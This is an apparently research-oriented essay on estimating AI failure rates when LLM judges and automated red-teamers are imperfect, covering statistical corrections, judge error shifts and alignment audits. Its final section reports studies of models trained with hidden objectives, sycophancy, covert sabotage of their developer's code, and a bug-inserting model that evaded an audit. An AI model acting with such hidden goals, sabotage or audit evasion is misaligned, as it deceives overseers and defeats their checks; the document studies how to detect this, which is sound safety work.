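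Language models may share blind spots for many reasons. Chen and colleagues list shared training texts, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment methods, as well as distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. They therefore drop the assumption of conditional independence. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found substantial dependence between judges even after accounting for the true label and transcript length. Medical tests can also be dependent. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, two tests may measure the same biomarker, or all of the tests may work better on severe cases, and ignoring this dependence can bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence.

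Statisticians can add the dependence to the model, but with three judges, the model without it already uses all seven numbers. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis to Evaluate Conditionally Dependent Diagnostic Tests*, find that the extra terms leave too little information for a unique estimate. A good fit also doesn't show that the added terms are right. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) reports Albert and Dodd's finding that models with different kinds of dependence can fit the data equally well and still give different accuracy figures.

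Ameur and colleagues instead limit how far the judges can depart from independence. In a simulated example with a true rate of 52.5%, assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2%, while allowing for the actual dependence gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. The limit can't come from the same verdicts, so they advise having people label a random sample when there is money for it and treating the panel of judges as a secondary check.

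### Boundedly bad judges

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines assumed limits on a judge's error rates with data. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, uses a small set of human-labelled outputs and a much larger set that only a judge has labelled. It finds the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate that make both sets most probable, while keeping the judge's error rates within fixed intervals. The intervals prevent a few odd labels from producing implausible estimates of those error rates.

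One experiment estimated how often a small Qwen model misclassified toxic comments, with a Llama model as the judge. Another estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, with a larger Llama model as the judge. The constraints cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods that combine human and judge labels. Sorting outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately raised the reduction to about 23% in the first experiment and more than 30% in the second, when human labels were scarce. Because these are squared errors, a 9% reduction makes the typical error less than 5% smaller, and a 30% reduction makes it about 16% smaller.

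Despite the paper's title, its method still requires checking the judge against human labels, because Shen and colleagues calculate the intervals from those labels. The method also doesn't work well for rare failures. In simulations with a true failure rate of 1% and 100 human labels, the average estimate was about 1.8%, even for a judge with 99% sensitivity and specificity. The root-mean-square error for that judge was nearly 8 percentage points, so a few runs must have been badly wrong. About 37% of the time, a sample of 100 labels contains no failures. When that happens, the method gives sensitivity an interval of 12.5% to 87.5%, which comes entirely from its assumption that every sensitivity is equally likely.

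Shen and colleagues prove that if an analyst fixes the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values, the estimate stays biased however much data is collected. When 2% of outputs are failures, a mistake in the false positive rate biases the estimate 49 times as much as an equal mistake in sensitivity. The false positive rate matters here because a best estimate has to subtract the false positives from the flags, whereas the upper limit of w/a assumes there are none.

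### Bounds or priors

A Bayesian can always get an answer from the unlabelled judge's flags by putting a prior (a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing the data) on the judge's error rates and on the failure rate. The previous section did this in a simple case, where the judge was possibly worthless.

The approach has a good record in medicine, where real tests of accuracy can inform the prior. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, recommend it for rare diseases because slight uncertainty about a test's accuracy can greatly change the estimated prevalence. In a Stanford study of coronavirus in Santa Clara County, 1.5% of people tested positive, and the researchers put the infection rate between 0.7% and 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford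 study* (2020) gives a wider range, 0.3% to 2.4%, mostly because it allows the test's accuracy to differ between laboratories.

With no accuracy data, the prior does much more of the work. Assume that the judge never flags a safe transcript and that the flagged share is exactly 1%. Sensitivity times the failure rate must then equal 1%. The data rule out every other combination but can't choose between, say, a sensitivity of 50% with a failure rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 10% with a failure rate of 10%. Three reviewers with different priors would reach these conclusions:

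| Sensitivities the reviewer considers equally likely | Prior on the failure rate | Probability that the 2% claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | All rates equally likely | 30% |
| 10% to 100% | 0.1–1% as likely as 1–10%, and so on | 56% |
| 50% to 100% | Either of the above | 100% |

Ten million more transcripts would not change any of the three answers. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains the general reason. The data are equally probable under every value in the identified set, so they never change the relative weights the prior gives those values.

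Bayesians can reply that bounds also express beliefs. Assuming a sensitivity of at least 50% rules out 49% completely, which is a more extreme opinion than most priors express. A developer also has to decide whether to release the model, and a range of 0 to 100% doesn't help with that decision. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a prior can sometimes identify a quantity that the data alone can't, and that it can be better to work with an unidentified model than to add assumptions until it gives one answer. For a panel of judges, using a broad prior over their shared mistakes seems more honest than pretending that they share none.

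A reader who sees only "56%" can't tell how little of it came from the transcripts. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), on models of the economy, notes that in some applications much of the apparent information came from the prior. In a safety case, the developer who wants to release the model may also choose the prior. One remedy, which *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* adopts, is to use every prior that fits the assumptions, but here that leads back to the same answer as the bounds. With sensitivity anywhere from 10% to 100%, the probability of the 2% claim ranges from 0 to 100%, because some of those priors put all their weight on a failure rate of 1% and others put it all on 10%.

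A developer can easily report the two approaches together, as the econometricians Moon and Schorfheide recommend in work that *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) cites. The developer can state that, at a flagged share of 1%, the claim is certain to hold if the judge catches at least half of all failures, and then say how probable it is that the judge does so and why. Reviewers who reject the developer's prior can still use the first part. They also know to ask for a test of the judge on known failures like the ones the model might produce, with a count of how many it flags.

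## What human labels add, and when measured error rates stop applying

If a developer has people label some transcripts and runs the judge on the same ones, the developer can measure the judge's sensitivity instead of arguing for a minimum. The same labels also give the judge's false positive rate, the share of safe transcripts that it flags (one minus its specificity). With both numbers, the developer can estimate the failure rate itself, not just an upper limit on it.

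### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language model judges. As before, the flagged share equals sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate), and solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

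The subtraction on top takes out the false alarms, and the division makes up for the failures that the judge missed. For the judge that flagged 1% of 10,000 transcripts, a sensitivity of 80% leads to these estimates:

| False positive rate | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25% |
| 0.5% | 0.63% |
| 1% | 0% |
| 2% | −1.3% |

A negative failure rate is impossible, but a negative estimate can reveal a problem with the judge's measured error rate. A judge that flags 2% of safe transcripts would have flagged about 200 of the 10,000 even if the model had never failed. This one flagged 100, and that gap is too large to be chance, so the 2% must be wrong for these transcripts. Either somebody measured it badly or they measured it on transcripts of a different kind. Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at 0 and 1, which is reasonable in a published result, but the developer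 should look at the estimate before cutting it off.

The table also shows that changing the false positive rate by a fraction of a percentage point can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose people label 1,000 safe transcripts and find that the judge flagged five of them. The 95% interval for the false positive rate then runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, and the estimated failure rate runs from about 1% to below zero.

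### Too few failures in a random sample

Sensitivity is harder to measure because only unsafe transcripts provide information about it. If the model fails 2% of the time, a random sample of 100 transcripts contains two failures on average, and 13% of such samples contain none. If a sample contains two failures and the judge catches both, the judge's measured sensitivity is 100%, but the 95% interval runs from 16% to 100%, so it could still be missing most failures. To collect 50 failures this way, people would need to label about 2,500 transcripts.

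With planted failures, or real ones from older models, 50 labelled examples can replace thousands of random labels. Suppose the judge catches 40 of the 50. The 95% interval for its sensitivity is then about 66% to 90%. The true flagged share could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, and 1.2% divided by 0.66 is 1.8%, so the 2% claim holds without anyone measuring the false positive rate. This works only if the judge catches the new model's failures as often as it catches the planted or older ones.

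### A test that allows for an imperfect judge

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. It works as follows:

1. People label a small random set of transcripts and the judge labels the same set. The developer calculates the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate from the two sets of labels.
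2. The developer works out what share of transcripts the judge would flag if the model failed at exactly the limit.
3. It subtracts a margin for sampling error, which gives a threshold.
4. The judge labels a much larger set. The model passes if the flagged share is below the threshold.

Write L for the limit, S for sensitivity and F for the false positive rate. The share in the second step is T = S × L + F × (1 − L). To hold the chance of passing a model that should fail at about 5%, the threshold is

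T − 1.645 × √[ T(1 − T)/n + L² × S(1 − S)/u + (1 − L)² × F(1 − F)/s ]

where n is the number of transcripts in the large set, and u and s are the numbers of unsafe and safe transcripts in the small one. The three terms under the root allow for chance in the flags, in the measured sensitivity and in the measured false positive rate. Fewer human labels make the last two larger and the test harder to pass.

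Suppose people label 2,000 transcripts for the running example and find 10 failures. The judge flagged eight of those failures and 10 of the 1,990 safe transcripts. If the failure rate were at the 2% limit, the judge would flag about 2.1% of transcripts. Subtracting a margin of about 0.5 percentage points gives a threshold of about 1.55%. The judge flagged 1%, so the model passes. More than half of the variance used to calculate the margin comes from having only 10 labelled failures.

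But the test can be badly wrong with fewer labels. Suppose people label only 100 transcripts and find two failures, and the judge caught both and raised no false alarms. The measured sensitivity is 100% and the measured false positive rate is 0%, so the last two terms under the root vanish and the formula treats the judge as perfect. The threshold is then about 1.8%, and the model passes easily. But a judge that catches only 40% of failures would catch both about one time in six. If that judge flags 1% of transcripts, 2.5% are unsafe.

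Feng and colleagues' proof allows for this by guaranteeing that the chance of a wrong pass is at most 5% plus an amount that shrinks as the samples grow, including the sample of labelled failures. They acknowledge that their approximation may be poor when failures are rare, and suggest using exact intervals instead. They also warn developers to choose the judge on separate data, because picking the one that looks best on the labelled set makes a wrong pass more likely.

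### When human labels do better alone

In the example with 2,000 labels, the developer didn't need the judge. Ten failures in 2,000 is a rate of 0.5%, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.9%, so the human labels alone establish the 2% claim.

Feng and colleagues give a general rule for this. When both sets are large, their test is more likely than the human labels alone to pass a model that deserves to pass if, and only if,

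(S − F)² > [ L² × S(1 − S)/R + (1 − L)² × F(1 − F)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

where R is the model's true failure rate. The left side measures how well the judge separates unsafe transcripts from safe ones. The right side compares the noise in the judge's measured error rates with the noise in a plain human count. When failures are rare, R(1 − R) is small and a human count is already within a fraction of a percentage point of the truth, so the judge must be extremely good to improve on it.

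With a limit of 5%, a true failure rate of 2% and a judge with 90% sensitivity, the decision depends on the judge's false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 2%, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 1.50, so the developer should drop the judge and use the human labels alone. At 0.1%, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.62, so the judge is worth keeping. The decision changes at about 0.5%. Labelling more failures wouldn't make the first judge worth keeping, because false positives alone contribute 0.92 to the right side, which is already more than the 0.77 on the left.

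The judge in the running example also fails the rule. With a limit of 2%, a sensitivity of 80%, a false positive rate of 0.5% and a true failure rate of 0.63%, the left side is 0.63 and the right side is 2.4. In practice, a developer would have to guess the true failure rate to use the rule, because the test is meant to find that rate. Here the judge fails for any guess below about 1.5%, but it would be worth keeping for guesses between about 1.5% and the 2% limit.

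Lee and colleagues reach a similar result for the corrected estimate. If a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and that accuracy is below about 85%, the corrected estimate always has more sampling error than a count of the same number of human labels, no matter how many other answers the judge labels. When the failure rate is 1%, the judge needs to be about 99% accurate. They tested seven recent judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on the human labels alone. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

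### Prediction-powered inference

Dropping the judge from Feng and colleagues' test doesn't mean that its flags are useless. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human count and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = failure rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged share of all transcripts − flagged share of the labelled sample)

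Suppose people label a random 500 of 10,000 transcripts and find that 1% are unsafe. The judge flags 1.4% of those 500 but only 1% of all 10,000, so the sample probably contains a higher share of unsafe transcripts than the full set. With a weight λ of 0.5, half of that 0.4-point difference is subtracted, which lowers the estimate from 1% to 0.8%.

The judge's error rates don't appear in the formula. If the judge raises many false alarms, it raises them in both the sample and the full set, and they cancel on average. So the estimate is right on average for any fixed weight, as long as the labelled transcripts are a random sample of the full set.

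The original method uses a weight of 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight that minimises the estimate's variance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives this weight as approximately

θ(1 − θ) × J / [w(1 − w)]

where θ is the true rate, w is the flagged share and J is the judge's sensitivity minus its false positive rate. For the judge in the running example, the weight is about 0.5. For a judge that flags safe and unsafe transcripts equally often, J is zero, so the weight is zero and only the human labels remain. PPI++ therefore discounts a mediocre judge and discards a worthless one, and the labels set the size of the discount, so nobody has to argue for it.

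PPI++ also gets some value from the judge that failed Feng and colleagues' rule. If the judge can label an unlimited number of transcripts, PPI++ needs about 40% fewer human labels than a plain count to reach the same precision. In Feng and colleagues' own experiments, prediction-powered methods also usually beat their test, though neither came close to a test given the judge's exact error rates. They defend their method by arguing that it shows how the judge errs, which helps people choose a better judge.

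Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if an automated judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's errors can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

When failures are rare, a judge that makes as many mistakes as the model it grades saves less than half the labels in prediction-powered inference. The share that PPI++ saves is the squared correlation between the judge's flags and the true labels. If the judge catches every failure and raises one false alarm for each, the squared correlation is just under a half. If some of its mistakes are misses instead, the correlation is lower. The judge in the running example misses about 13 of 63 failures and raises about 50 false alarms, so it errs about as often as the model, and it saves 40% of the labels.

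This standard is demanding for safety testing. If a model fails once in 1,000 conversations, a judge has to be right more than 99.9% of the time before it could reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The required accuracy rises as models fail less often.

Prediction-powered inference and the Rogan–Gladen correction also rely on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if failures are more common among the labelled transcripts than among the rest, while the Rogan–Gladen correction isn't, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both groups. A developer can avoid the bias in prediction-powered inference by drawing its labelled sample at random from the new model's transcripts. Anyone who reuses old labels is relying on the judge's error rates staying the same from one set of transcripts to another, which a developer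 can't ensure.

### Error rates that change with the writing

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether a judge's error rates survive a change of style. They took 100 responses to harmful requests, half of them unsafe according to a majority of three people, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. A person who couldn't see the original labels then labelled the new versions and agreed with the originals almost perfectly. Any change in a judge's verdicts therefore came from the style. The four judges were open models that their developers had trained for this task and released in 2024:

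| Judge | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, story | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 88% | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% | 98% | 12% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 responses, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. Still, the first three judges all became more lenient towards stories, while bullet points made little difference to any of them.

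Correcting for the original error rates would make the estimate worse. The HarmBench judge flagged 39 of the 100 stories, but 50 of the 100 were unsafe. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with the original detection rate of 88% and false-alarm rate of 22% gives an estimate of 26%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 39%. The formula subtracts false alarms that the judge no longer raises and adds back too few of the unsafe stories it misses.

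*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found similar effects in general-purpose models. The study used 11 models from 2023 and 2024 as judges, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, and asked them which of two responses to a safety-related prompt was safer. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one began by apologizing for being unable to answer, and then answered anyway. The correct verdict was a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic version won more often than it lost, by a margin of 97% of all comparisons. With Command R, it lost more often than it won, by a margin of 49%. Command R Plus was almost unaffected by the apology.

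The effects were smaller when the researchers compared responses from two different models, as a real evaluation would. Adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the responses changed it by up to 29 points. These figures come from comparisons between responses, so they can't be converted directly into a sensitivity.

A judge's good validation result may not carry over to other models. If most of the safe responses in a validation set begin with an apology, a judge can agree with people by looking for apologies. It will do badly on a model that refuses without apologising, or one that apologises and complies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed most with people weren't necessarily the least affected by such superficial features.

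*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judges under red-teaming conditions. The study used five methods to try to get harmful answers from four open models, then compared human labels for 6,642 of the outputs with the verdicts of four specialised judges from 2024, including HarmBench and Llama Guard 3. On a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges were only slightly more accurate than guessing. On answers to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. The judge and the type of request were the same, so the difference of 13 percentage points came from the tested model.

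The headline result sounds worse than it is, because people labelled only outputs that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. They agreed with it on 1,437 of the 6,642 (22%). StrongREJECT had therefore misclassified every safe response in the set, and easy refusals were absent. The four judges would surely be more accurate on a full set of outputs. The study also doesn't measure sensitivity over all outputs, because it leaves out any harmful ones that StrongREJECT missed. It does show that a judge can be nearly useless for checking another judge's flags even if it scored well in its original validation.

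Most of these judges are at least two years old, so their exact error rates are weak evidence about a judge that a developer would choose today. But newer judges have similar problems. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 general and specialised judges use information in the prompt and follow a changed definition of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed a verdict when the context or the definition conflicted with the criteria for safety they already applied. A judge's error rates under a standard definition may therefore not hold for developers who write their own definition of failure, for example one that allows an action in a test environment and forbids it elsewhere.

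### Error rates that change with the tested model

Developers usually want to validate a judge once and then use it on every new model. Fiedler tested this shortcut on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and the 2026 model Gemma 4 31B, marked answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges had to recognise correct answers rather than safe ones, but the statistics are the same.

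In biology, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 were both much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. On the J scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma 4 did better on both, at 0.18 and 0.53, but the gap between its scores was at least as large. Both judges were especially bad at spotting Gemma 3's wrong answers.

Gemma 3 was the better model by 4.8 percentage points, but the judges' raw marks put it about 12 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge and 22 points behind with Gemma 4, and neither 95% interval came near the true difference. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed this false confidence but produced intervals about 100 percentage points wide. PPI++ with separate labels for each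 model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points, roughly three times the true lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between them, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but failing to find one isn't enough to justify using them. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the two models were practically tied, yet correcting both with shared error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 6 to 9 points, with intervals that excluded a tie.

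Ameur and colleagues derive how far off a corrected estimate will be when the error rates have changed. For failure rates, the formula is

error = [ true rate × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (change in false positive rate) ] / (old sensitivity − old false positive rate)

where each change is the new value minus the old one. In the running example, a developer that measured a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5% on an older model would estimate a failure rate of 0.63% for the new one. The same 100 flags could mean something quite different:

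| Judge's sensitivity on the new model | False positive rate on the new model | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 0.63% |
| 40% | 0.5% | 1.27% |
| 80% | 0% | 1.25% |
| 40% | 0% | 2.5% |

Halving the sensitivity causes about as much error in the corrected estimate as lowering the false positive rate by half a percentage point, because safe transcripts far outnumber unsafe ones. If both happen, the 2% claim is false even though the corrected estimate is less than a third of the limit. The change of style that Eiras and colleagues made lowered both rates for three of their four judges.

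Judges have more opportunity to err when they grade AI agents, because the transcripts can be very long. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks on which experts had labelled whether agents succeeded. Three judges, two of them based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the transcripts, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. When the analysts corrected one agent's success rate using judge error rates measured on the other agents, the result was wrong by anything from +10 to −19 percentage points. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun this analysis, and they stress that it doesn't prove length is the cause, because long transcripts may also come from harder tasks.

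Their own tests, which are partly simulated, used four agents that produced different kinds of transcripts. Even with the judge's average error rates known exactly, the standard correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 runs. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote isn't a general solution either, because on transcripts where the judge is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often.

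### Correct, report a range or label again

Ameur and colleagues propose a rule for when to correct a judge's results. The developer groups transcripts by features that may affect the judge, such as length and type of task. The developer may then correct the results for a group if the labelled set contains both safe and unsafe transcripts from that group, and the judge does better than guessing on them. The rule assumes that the judge's errors depend only on those features and the true label, so that long coding transcripts with the same true label are equally hard to judge, whichever model produced them.

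When some groups don't have enough labels, the developer should report a range for the overall rate that allows for any failure rate from 0 to 100% in those groups. In Ameur and colleagues' example, the groups with enough labels contribute 44.5 percentage points to an agent's success rate, and the other groups make up 20% of its transcripts, so the success rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short transcripts to all transcripts gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

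Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of at most 2%, and the covered transcripts contribute 0.6 percentage points. Because every uncovered transcript might be a failure, the uncovered ones can make up no more than 1.4% of the total. If they make up more, the top of the range exceeds 2%, unless the developer has an independent reason to think that failures are rare in the uncovered groups.

Covering every group takes a lot of labels. Ameur and colleagues divided transcripts into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five labels of each kind per group. The groups that met this requirement contained 21% of the tested agent's transcripts with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800. The typical error fell from 19 percentage points to 8. The typical error was about 2 points when people instead labelled a random 12% of the tested agent's own transcripts and a method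 related to prediction-powered inference combined those labels with the judge's verdicts.

If there is money for new labels, Ameur and colleagues would spend it on labeling a random sample of the tested model's own transcripts. The validity of the resulting estimate depends on the random draw and the quality of the human labels. The judge's accuracy affects only the estimate's precision.

The sample can be much smaller than 12% if the developer only needs to show that the failure rate is below a limit. In the running example, the developer can count all 100 flagged transcripts as failures without reading them, and have people label 300 random transcripts from the 9,900 that the judge didn't flag. If all 300 are safe, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 98, are unsafe. Adding the 100 flagged transcripts gives a total of at most about 198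 failures, just under 2% of the 10,000.

At five minutes per transcript, this takes about three working days, and it requires no assumptions about the judge. A bad judge leaves more failures among the 9,900 unflagged transcripts for people to find, so success is more likely with a good one. If there are 63 failures and the judge flagged 50 of them, a sample of 300 unflagged transcripts will contain no failures about 67% of the time. If people instead ignored the judge and labelled 300 transcripts from the whole set, they could establish the 2% limit only about 44% of the time.

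The developer must choose the number 300 in advance. If it finds a failure and keeps labelling until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Ameur and colleagues simulated evaluators who recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 transcripts. The interval contained the true value at every step in only 53.5% of the runs. They also describe a wider interval that allows for repeated checking, which contained the true value at every step in 99.5% of the runs. A developer that wants to be able to stop early can use this interval, but it will need more labels to establish the claim.

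## Automated red-teaming that finds nothing

A random sample of transcripts can show that a model rarely fails in ordinary conversations. It reveals much less about a flaw that appears only in unusual situations, such as a tendency to sabotage code only when it belongs to the model's developer. Developers use automated red-teamers to look for flaws like that. If a red-teamer's error rate is unknown, that matters much more when the search finds nothing than when it finds a failure.

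### Found failures and empty searches

When an automated red-teamer finds a failure, a person can check it by reading the transcript. In a follow-up to its research on models that resort to blackmail, Anthropic's researchers thought up situations in which a failure would plausibly do harm, ran them with Petri and examined the results by hand. Even if nine in ten of a tool's findings are false alarms, the tenth is still a failure, and the only loss from the false alarms is the time spent reading them. Confirmed failures can also change a developer's conclusions. After the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

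Evidence of misalignment should come from what a model did rather than what it admits. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, and found that the models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have.

When automated red-teaming finds nothing, people have no failure to check. The model may have no flaw, or the search may have missed one. For a flaw to come to light, the red-teamer has to create a situation that triggers it, the judge has to notice it, and somebody has to report it to the people who decide about release. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a theoretical model of AI audits, gives that last step its own probability, because an auditor may catch a fault and still not report it.

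### What an empty search is worth

Let d be the probability that one search finds a certain kind of flaw if the model has it. Assume that people check every finding, so a model without the flaw always ends up with an empty result. If the model does have the flaw, n independent searches all miss it with probability (1 − d)^n. The likelihood ratio for "no flaw" is therefore

1 / (1 − d)^n

With d = 0.5, ten empty searches have a ratio of 1,024.

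Usually nobody knows d. Suppose it is the same for every search and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The probability that n searches all miss the flaw is then the average of (1 − d)^n, which is 1/(n + 1), so the likelihood ratio is only n + 1. Ten empty searches give a ratio of 11 instead of 1,024, even though the average d is still 0.5. If a flaw exists, a long run of empty searches suggests that the tool is bad at finding it and will probably miss it next time too.

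The tool may also be completely unable to find the flaw, for example because the flaw appears only in a language that the red-teamer never uses. Let q be the probability of that. However many searches the developer runs, they will all miss the flaw with probability at least q, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/q. Starting from a 10% chance that the model has the flaw, the probability falls as follows:

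| Empty searches | d is 0.5 | d is anywhere from 0 to 1 | Same, but with q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.11% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.01% | 2.2% |

In the last column, the ratio can't exceed 5, so the probability never falls below about 2.2%. Getting it down to 1% would require a q of about 9% or less. Someone who considers all values of q equally likely should use the average, 50%. The ratio then can't exceed 2, so the initial 10% never falls below 5.3%.

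Both d and q depend on the kind of flaw. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes a model that is misaligned in most situations from one misaligned in only a few narrow ones. Anthropic considers its audits better evidence about the first kind, which it also thinks is more dangerous, and relies more on monitoring and trial use by its staff for the second. Suppose a flaw appears in one conversation in 10,000 and the red-teamer cannot steer towards it. An audit of 2,100 conversations would miss it about 81% of the time, so a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

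### Testing auditors with planted flaws

Researchers estimate detection rates by planting flaws. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and see whether the auditors find it. A model made for this purpose is called a model organism.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test with human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and three of four teams found the model's hidden goal. People can take the test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), a single agent run on the same model found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. If the runs were independent, just four would include a success about 43% of the time.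 So either the runs tended to fail in the same way, or the pooling step often dropped the right answer. A different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in four ways and trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best extra tool. That tool uses a helper model to write many pieces of text for the tested model to continue.

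If every run had a 35.5% chance of finding any flaw, 16 runs would all miss it about once in 1,100 tries. But the rate varied enormously between behaviours:

| Planted behaviour | Runs that found it by chat alone | Runs that found it with another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information if users might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64, with Petri transcripts |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with Petri transcripts |
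| Sceptical of AI regulation (one training method only) | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16, with a tool that writes the start of the model's answers |

If a run using chat alone has a 1 in 16 chance of finding the scepticism about regulation, there is a 36% chance that another 16 such runs would all miss it. An auditor who used the average detection rate instead would give those empty runs a likelihood ratio of about 1,100, when the right figure is closer to 2.8. Switching tools would help far more than repeating the search.

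AuditBench's success rates aren't quite the d in the formula. The agent had to end every run with ten guesses, so it could never report finding nothing. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any guess was right, but in a real audit somebody would have to work out which guess was correct.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releases. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide the sabotage, and mixed them with two harmless versions. Anthropic's internal version of Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts, but its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri's judge had scored individual transcripts from the other two correctly almost every time, but many transcripts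 of milder misbehaviour obscured this evidence. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours. This result is encouraging, but catching three out of three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate from about 29% to 100%.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026 reports that an audit failed to detect a model the company had trained to put bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same external memory file. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour. Repeating the audit wouldn't help if none of its scenarios run over several sessions with a shared file, which is the situation that q represents. Anthropic considers the miss consistent with its view that audits may overlook behaviours that rarely or never occur in the situations they cover.

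Anthropic counts all its earlier exercises of this kind as successes, including the one that found seven of ten behaviours. If each planted model or behaviour is counted once, its audits have found 15 of 19, with varying amounts of human help. They missed about a fifth, which happens to match the q of 0.2 in the table. This isn't an estimate of q, because a longer search might have found some of the missed flaws, and because the researchers chose which flaws to plant.

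thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the release, takes the miss as confirmation that fairly simple strategies could get a misaligned model through all the tests, but is still confident that Anthropic is right about this model. These views are compatible. Someone who thought a dangerous flaw unlikely before the audit can still think so afterwards, even if the audit added little.

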